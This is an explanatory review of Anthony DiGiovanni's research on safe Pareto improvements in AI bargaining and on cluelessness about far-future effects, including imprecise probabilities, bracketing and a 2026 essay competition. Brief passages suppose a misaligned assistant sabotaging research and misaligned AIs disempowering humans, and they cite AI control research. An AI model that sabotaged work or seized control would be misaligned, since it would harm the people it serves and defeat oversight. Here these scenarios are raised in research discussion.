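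The research is meant to inform a pitch to technical staff at AI companies, who may know nothing about programs that read each other's code. DiGiovanni wants them to keep safe Pareto improvements possible where this takes little effort, and he isn't asking for expensive changes to training. The pitch will include historical precedents such as single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, and explain how these precedents differ from the AI case.

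The third workstream prepares for AI systems to do more of the research. As of April 2026, DiGiovanni had found models mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material, but he thought the set of tasks they could help with might soon grow quickly. It is hard to know when to trust them, because a conceptual argument can look convincing and still contain a subtle flaw. He and his colleagues are building a benchmark whose tasks include spotting confused uses of key terms, separating serious objections from superficial ones, and reproducing results that CLR has not published. For now they plan to use it only internally, because AI companies could otherwise train on it and improve their models' general reasoning.

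DiGiovanni is less worried about a misaligned assistant sabotaging this research. SPIs are supposed to benefit every party, and that includes the misaligned AI.

### Why AIs that can make conditional promises might still clash

Two later posts move away from the assumptions of the 2025 paper. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published in June 2026, DiGiovanni describes two AIs, Alice and Bob, in the period before each knows which program the other has committed to. At any moment, either can commit to a restriction on its future program, open or close a channel for learning about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. After this period, the programs report their demands and what they will do if bargaining fails.

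The AIs no longer have to commit at the same time, maximise expected utility or be able to verify each other's source code. They can also commit in stages. For example, an AI might first hand its decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal and leave the choice of a full program until later.

DiGiovanni still assumes that all commitments are fully credible, that there is no private information, and that only two AIs interact at a time. He doesn't expect the first two simplifications to change which remedies look most promising. The model also leaves out strategic choices by human developers, so it can't yet represent some of the decisions the agenda is most concerned with.

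The second post, *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026), discusses why AIs with such abilities would ever make incompatible demands. Conditional promises solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. But as DiGiovanni pointed out in an earlier post, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, they don't help when the AIs disagree about which efficient outcome to aim for.

Bob could try to avoid a clash by reading Alice's program before choosing his own. But Alice can anticipate this and have her program demand more from anyone who looks first, since someone who looks is probably prepared to adapt. Suppose looking guarantees Bob 30 per cent of the resource, while committing to a demand of 50 per cent without looking gets him either that or nothing. If he cares only about his average share, he does better not to look whenever he thinks Alice's program is more than 60 per cent likely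 to accept his demand.

Bob has the same problem if his program automatically lowers its demands after a clash, because Alice's program can demand more from programs built that way. A renegotiation program avoids this by departing from its default only if the other side hasn't raised its demands in response.

DiGiovanni also argues that Alice and Bob may fail to agree even if they reason alike, because two AIs can accept the same theory of rational choice and still model the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence.

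DiGiovanni concludes that researchers shouldn't take for granted that AIs will reach a Nash equilibrium. Reaching one requires the AIs to predict each other correctly, and they can have good reasons not to learn enough to do so. Defenders of the assumption can answer that capable agents will learn to predict each other from past behaviour. DiGiovanni responds that past dealings may have involved much lower stakes, and that the other AI will have changed its beliefs since then, so it is unclear how to extrapolate from those dealings.

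He doesn't claim that conflict is inevitable, and his argument includes no estimate of how likely it is. He recommends asking which beliefs AIs could plausibly hold about each other and which choices would look best to them given those beliefs. This gives more importance to the least secure part of the 2025 paper, its assumptions about what each player believes the other will do.

Another 2026 post from the Center on Long-Term Risk discusses why an agent might expect to do better by opting out of an SPI. It uses renegotiation as an example and identifies three obstacles, which are the incentive to make higher demands, the wish to signal aggressiveness, and the difficulty of agreeing on which SPI to use. It also describes when each obstacle disappears.

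One LessWrong commenter thought that sufficiently smart agents would have no trouble agreeing on fair deals. In the commenter's view, they could follow a policy that makes unfair demands unprofitable without always destroying everything in response, so nobody would rationally threaten them. DiGiovanni answered that the policy deters only those who know about it in time. For example, Bob may commit to a high demand because he expects Alice to follow some other policy. He would have chosen differently had he known hers, but by then he is already committed.

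Vojta Kovarik, who has written about objections to surrogate goals, suggested that the agenda include a list of scenarios where SPIs should help if most of the research succeeded. Kovarik had thought about SPIs a good deal but kept choosing other projects for lack of a good way to make progress. DiGiovanni agreed that concrete scenarios matter but wasn't sure what Kovarik had in mind and asked for an example. Kovarik gave a deliberately exaggerated one from outside the subject.

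The scenarios that DiGiovanni already planned to collect don't quite meet the request, because they show how AIs could lose the option of using SPIs, not what they would gain from using them. His June post goes a little further by listing things that AIs might bargain over, including computing power, legal settlements and the contents of a document setting out how a jointly trained successor should behave. But it doesn't describe how any of these disputes could lead to a conflict that an SPI would make less harmful.

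Later in 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk published DiGiovanni's "2027 SPI agenda plans". The team intends to keep asking experts for feedback and wouldn't be surprised if its priorities changed.

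## Whether anyone can know that an action improves the far future

The case for the SPI agenda depends on the belief that making SPIs more likely would improve the future. In a second line of work, DiGiovanni asks what could justify such a belief. Any intervention has countless side effects across the whole future, and nobody has thought about most of them in any detail. He argues that people who care impartially about all these effects are clueless, meaning they have no justification for judging one action's total consequences better than another's.

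### Beliefs without a single number

He sets out the argument in *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, a sequence of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, and recommends two earlier posts as background. One of them, "Winning isn't enough" (2024), with Clifton as first author, responds to people who would rather do what works than argue about principles. Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that anyone who says a strategy works needs some account, even a rough and informal one, of why a good track record or a strong intuition is a guide to the strategy's overall consequences, including the ones nobody foresees.

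In the other post, "Should you go with your best guess?", DiGiovanni finds the arguments for the standard Bayesian view, that a rational person has one precise probability for every possibility, unconvincing. When the evidence doesn't favour one number over many others, he thinks rational belief is often better described by imprecise probabilities, which use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

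In an invented example, the expected value of a campaign, compared with doing nothing, ranges from −2 to +5 across the admissible distributions. DiGiovanni uses maximality, a rule on which one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution. The campaign is therefore neither better nor worse than doing nothing. The two aren't equally good either. If they were, adding 0.1 to the campaign's value would make it better than doing nothing, but the range would then be −1.9 to +5.1, so the campaign would still be neither better nor worse.

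Maximality compares options one distribution at a time, so two options with overlapping ranges can still be comparable. If a second campaign scored exactly 1 less than the first under every distribution, its range would be −3 to +4, and the first would be better.

### From unawareness to cluelessness

DiGiovanni published the core of the sequence in 2025 and restated its argument in June 2026 as three premises.

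Under the normative premise, to prefer action A to action B because of their consequences for everyone, one has to expect, in some sense, that an idealised version of oneself who could add up all the possible consequences would give A the higher expected value. "Expect" is deliberately loose and covers rough, informal weighing. But a rule of thumb that favours A isn't enough unless there is reason to think the rule tracks what the idealised self would conclude.

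According to the conceptual premise, someone with a coarse enough picture of the consequences has no grounds for expecting A's value to be higher, lower or the same. Impartial values apply to whole possible worlds, described in detail, while people reason with descriptions such as "misaligned AI takes over". That description covers worlds where the AI turns everything into paperclips and worlds where it leaves humans 1 per cent of the reachable universe. One probability distribution might give the paperclip worlds 80 per cent of the weight and another might give them 20 per cent, and DiGiovanni sees no non-arbitrary way to choose between them. He doesn't think a gut feeling can settle the choice, because it is one more piece of evidence to weigh against the others.

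The empirical premise is that people's understanding is this coarse for any two actions they might compare. DiGiovanni defends it in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) with two points that he credits to Clifton. One is that the possibilities people have thought of aren't a random sample of all the possibilities, since they depend on personal interests, chance conversations and biases for or against taking action. Suppose someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds learns that the campaign could help misaligned AIs take over by winning them human sympathy. To properly decide whether to be more pessimistic about the effects still undiscovered, and by how much, this person would need to know how likely the discovery was given different possible sets of undiscovered effects.

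The other point concerns possibilities that people have already considered. People can try to cover every future by sorting futures into categories based on features such as how hard it is to recognise sentience in an AI. But the number of categories grows exponentially with the number of features, and each category still contains many scenarios nobody has examined.

DiGiovanni uses the example of AI control, which is research on preventing AI systems from causing harm even if they are misaligned. In his example, this research could lower the probability that AIs disempower humans and then colonise space by as much as 2 percentage points, or raise it by as much as 1. It might raise the probability by making AI companies complacent or speeding up AI progress. He also doubts that colonisation by humans would clearly be better than colonisation by AIs, because the values of either might vary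 so much. Given these uncertainties, the research is beneficial on some estimates and harmful on others.

DiGiovanni says he made the numbers up, because he sees no basis for narrower ranges. The example shows how wide ranges lead to cluelessness, but it can't persuade someone who thinks the ranges are too wide. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, philosophers who defend prioritising the long-term future, say that no reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work against AI risk saves as little as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how easily such work could backfire.

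DiGiovanni thinks everyday choices, such as eating a sandwich, don't have this problem. People know roughly what a sandwich does to the body, and they have eaten many before without disaster. He thinks far-future choices differ from these in degree. A choice becomes a problem when comparing the options depends on arbitrary decisions about how to fill in missing details.

He also doesn't think the problem is necessarily permanent. Enough knowledge and a good enough theory could remove it, and he allows that advanced AI might one day provide both. But he suspects that some relevant facts, such as those about causally disconnected worlds, may never be knowable.

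The argument applies to impartial concern for all consequences and to any other value system that gives weight to very distant effects. It doesn't imply that nothing matters, since honesty, compassion and care for loved ones can still guide people who are clueless about total consequences. Within its scope, however, the conclusion is extreme. In the discussion thread for *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, a forum event in August 2026, someone asked DiGiovanni whether he had ever done anything justifiably better than an alternative in this impartial sense, such as thinking, breathing or declining to kick a puppy. He answered, "I think no." He thinks kicking puppies is wrong, but not because of the total consequences.

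### Whether past reversals show unawareness

Part of the evidence for the empirical premise is historical. DiGiovanni says that people in effective altruism have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of what does good, so they have probably missed others. When someone asked for the clearest example in *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread from July 2026, he suggested campaigns to make people eat less beef. He guessed that many animal advocates thought these were clearly good until they realised that people may switch to eating smaller animals, in which case many more animals suffer for the same amount of meat.

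The questioner had known about that problem for years and remembered reading about it in a 2007 post. At a 2015 conference, someone had also raised with the questioner the worry that warning people about AI could draw dangerous attention to it. On this account, advocates misjudged risks they already knew about. The questioner added that people at conferences now seemed mostly to be making the same points as in 2016 more precisely, with few wholly new ideas.

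DiGiovanni replied that many of these were cases of coarse awareness, in which people knew in outline that their work might backfire but gave this too little weight because they hadn't grasped the specific ways it could happen. This fits his definition of unawareness, but it also weakens the historical evidence. Almost any bad forecast misses some detail of how things turn out, and forecasters often correct such mistakes without giving up on forecasting.

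Another participant thought a movement this young was the wrong place to look and suggested gunpowder instead, which alchemists discovered while looking for eternal life. The first questioner found such historical examples less compelling than they appear, because research on how long the effects of past events last tends to find weaker effects than one might expect. But the questioner agreed that even if there have been few reversals so far, there could still be some in the future.

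### Whether unknown effects cancel out

Someone in the same thread asked why, if nobody knows which way the undiscovered effects point, we shouldn't treat them as balanced and decide on the rest. The question used an example from the philosopher James Joyce. An urn contains coins with a black side and a grey side. For every coin that lands grey with probability *x*, there is another that lands grey with probability 1 − *x*. If you draw a coin and toss it, the coin could have almost any bias, but Joyce holds that the probability of grey should be exactly one half, because the possibilities are symmetric.

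DiGiovanni accepts a probability of one half for the urn but denies that undiscovered effects are like the coins. He says that someone can have reason to think a set of possibilities is lopsided without being able to name any of those possibilities. One such reason is that people are biased in how they come up with hypotheses. Another is that each new discovery should change what people expect of the remaining unknowns, which disturbs any balance they had assumed.

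The harder follow-up question was how much imprecision those biases justify. They are themselves considerations that people have thought of, and they point in both directions, so they might justify only a limited amount, depending on how much they could plausibly matter. An action with strong enough evidence behind it could then still be judged better than the alternatives. To rule this out, DiGiovanni needs to show that the imprecision is large, and his general points about bias don't establish its size.

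### The 2026 critiques competition

*Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) invited essays responding to the sequence and offered $7,000 in prizes, plus up to $50,000 more for an original solution or a critique decisive enough to change the debate. The judges were DiGiovanni, Clifton and Andreas Mogensen, an Oxford philosopher who had written about cluelessness but had not worked on the sequence. When a forum user worried about the judges' incentives, the organisers agreed that the arrangement wasn't ideal and said they had tried to recruit other experts.

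In *Results*, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) reported 76 entries. Elliott Thornley won first prize, and Magnus Vinding shared second with someone writing as Impartial Partially. The judges saw some promise in the winning essays but hadn't significantly changed their minds. They withheld the large prize, which remains open.

Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, imagines a proposition so obscure that its admissible probabilities run from below 1 per cent to above 99 per cent. An agent can save 100 lives if it is true, save 100 lives if it is false, or save one life for certain. Each gamble saves less than one life in expectation under some admissible distribution, so by DiGiovanni's standard neither is better than the certain option. But the certain option is not the best of the three under any admissible distribution, and Thornley thinks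 it would be wrong to choose it.

Choosing between the two gambles by flipping a fair coin saves 50 lives in expectation whatever the probability of the proposition, so it beats the sure thing even under maximality. Thornley generalises the point with a known mathematical result. Under fairly standard conditions, if an option isn't best under any admissible distribution, some random mixture of the other options beats it under every admissible distribution.

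To show that this matters in practice, Thornley argued that a $5 donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation is never the best option, since reflection alone could hardly show it to be better than both a $4.99 donation and a $5.01 one. A commenter pointed out that the three donations might be tied, so one that isn't better than the other two needn't be worse than them. Thornley conceded that the test doesn't rule actions out. The alternative is to ask directly whether reflection could lead someone to judge an action best or tied for best, but that question is much harder to answer.

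Clifton called the argument neat but gave little weight to whether an action is best under a single distribution. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one distribution and terrible under another, where it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause. Thornley advises picking an admissible distribution and maximising expected value under it. Two people who do this could pick different distributions and spend their careers working against each other. The coin example shows that someone can be clueless about each of two gambles and still have good reason to prefer a mixture of them, but it gives very little help in choosing between real causes.

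In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), Vinding objects to maximality itself because a single distribution that doesn't favour an action can prevent any verdict, even if all the others favour it. Vinding would let justification come in degrees, which could be measured, for example, by dividing the distance between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For the invented campaign, whose range is −2 to +5, the result is 1.5 / 3.5, or about 0.43 in its favour.

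Clifton objects to the midpoint measure because adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse how it ranks them. DiGiovanni has a more basic worry. When he tries to compare two real actions, he sees no reason to think the upper end of the range is further from zero than the lower end, so the midpoint could fall on either side of zero.

Vinding thinks the arguments for some strategies are better than those against them, especially for building up resources and knowledge to use later. Doing so is valuable partly because it would let people act on considerations that nobody has thought of yet. DiGiovanni responds that any concrete way of building up resources and knowledge probably has large side effects too, for instance on which values end up controlling the future. Vinding grants this, but doesn't see why large and poorly understood side effects should rule out a comparison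 rather than just weaken it.

### Deciding on the effects one can judge

In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé start from the common-sense idea that people should set aside the consequences they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. They develop two versions of this idea, which can conflict.

- Bottom-up bracketing goes through the beneficiaries one at a time, sets aside those for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on the others.
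- Top-down bracketing looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries whose combined interests give a clear answer, and follows that answer.

In another invented example, an action makes Ann lose 1 unit of welfare for certain. In one state of the world Bea gains 10 and Cal loses 5, and in the other Bea loses 5 and Cal gains 10. The probability of the first state is anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent. It is unclear whether the action is good for Bea, and likewise for Cal, so bottom-up bracketing counts only Ann's loss and rejects the action. Top-down bracketing accepts it, because the three of them together gain 4 in either state. Rejecting an action that has the better total in every state violates what decision theorists call statewise dominance.

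*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) still defends the bottom-up version. In DiGiovanni's summary, altruistic reasons come from individual people, so if Ann has a clear complaint and nobody else does, it is hard to see why a verdict about the group should override her complaint. The essay moved him somewhat towards the bottom-up version, though he finds it more plausible to start from people at particular moments than from whole lives.

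The main objection to both versions is that their rankings can go in circles, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Someone with such preferences might accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Kollin and his co-authors respond that a natural extension of bracketing to sequences of choices avoids this. They conclude that bracketing favours causes with near-term benefits over attempts to shape the far future.

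DiGiovanni has since become less confident that bracketing gives usable advice. Its results depend on whether one counts by persons, by regions of space and time or by something else, and he thinks the choices with the best moral justification lead back to cluelessness. For example, a donation to prevent malaria seems good for some far-future people and bad for others, with no way to tell which group should count for more.

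In October 2025, he proposed applying the same idea to whole normative views, each of which combines a moral theory with principles for forming beliefs and making decisions. He calls this metanormative bracketing. It addresses a problem for people who are unsure which view is right and try to average over them. For a made-up example, suppose someone gives 10 per cent weight to a view on which kicking a puppy scores −10, and 90 per cent to a clueless view on which it scores anywhere from −100 to +100. The average then runs from −91 to +89, so it no longer shows that kicking the puppy is bad, even though that is clear on the first view.

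Under metanormative bracketing, an agent finds the largest set of views that together give a verdict, and acts on that verdict. In this case, the agent sets aside the clueless view and concludes that kicking the puppy is forbidden. Counting how many views permit each action would give the same result, but it would ignore how much is at stake on each view. DiGiovanni's method can still take stakes into account among the views it keeps.

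He admits it isn't clear how to divide up the views, or when one view should count as two. The method might also favour views that prioritise the far future, since more is at stake according to them, and he isn't confident that this would be a mistake. He still leans towards near-term causes because he thinks the views behind them rest on stronger reasons.

### What this means for work on s-risks

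The argument applies to any impartial way of valuing outcomes, including the suffering-focused ethics that first drew DiGiovanni to s-risks. In *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*, he considers whether helping others within a limited domain could be right even for someone who is clueless about the total effects. He has the intuition that it could be in the case of research into more humane slaughter of invertebrates, which doesn't seem likely to harm other animals much in the near term. The intuition doesn't extend to preventing digital suffering, because every intervention he knows of could too easily backfire. He also finds it suspiciously convenient when people discover that their original reasoning was confused but carry on with the same work.

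In June 2026, DiGiovanni described two people who work on AI risk. One has weighed the possible consequences and thinks the work is good in expectation. The other has no idea whether an idealised version of themselves would approve, but continues because nobody has offered anything better. He wrote that people like the second should admit this to themselves, because they will then be more open to a better option if one appears. He didn't say which person describes him. Neither post makes an exception for s-risks or safe Pareto improvements.
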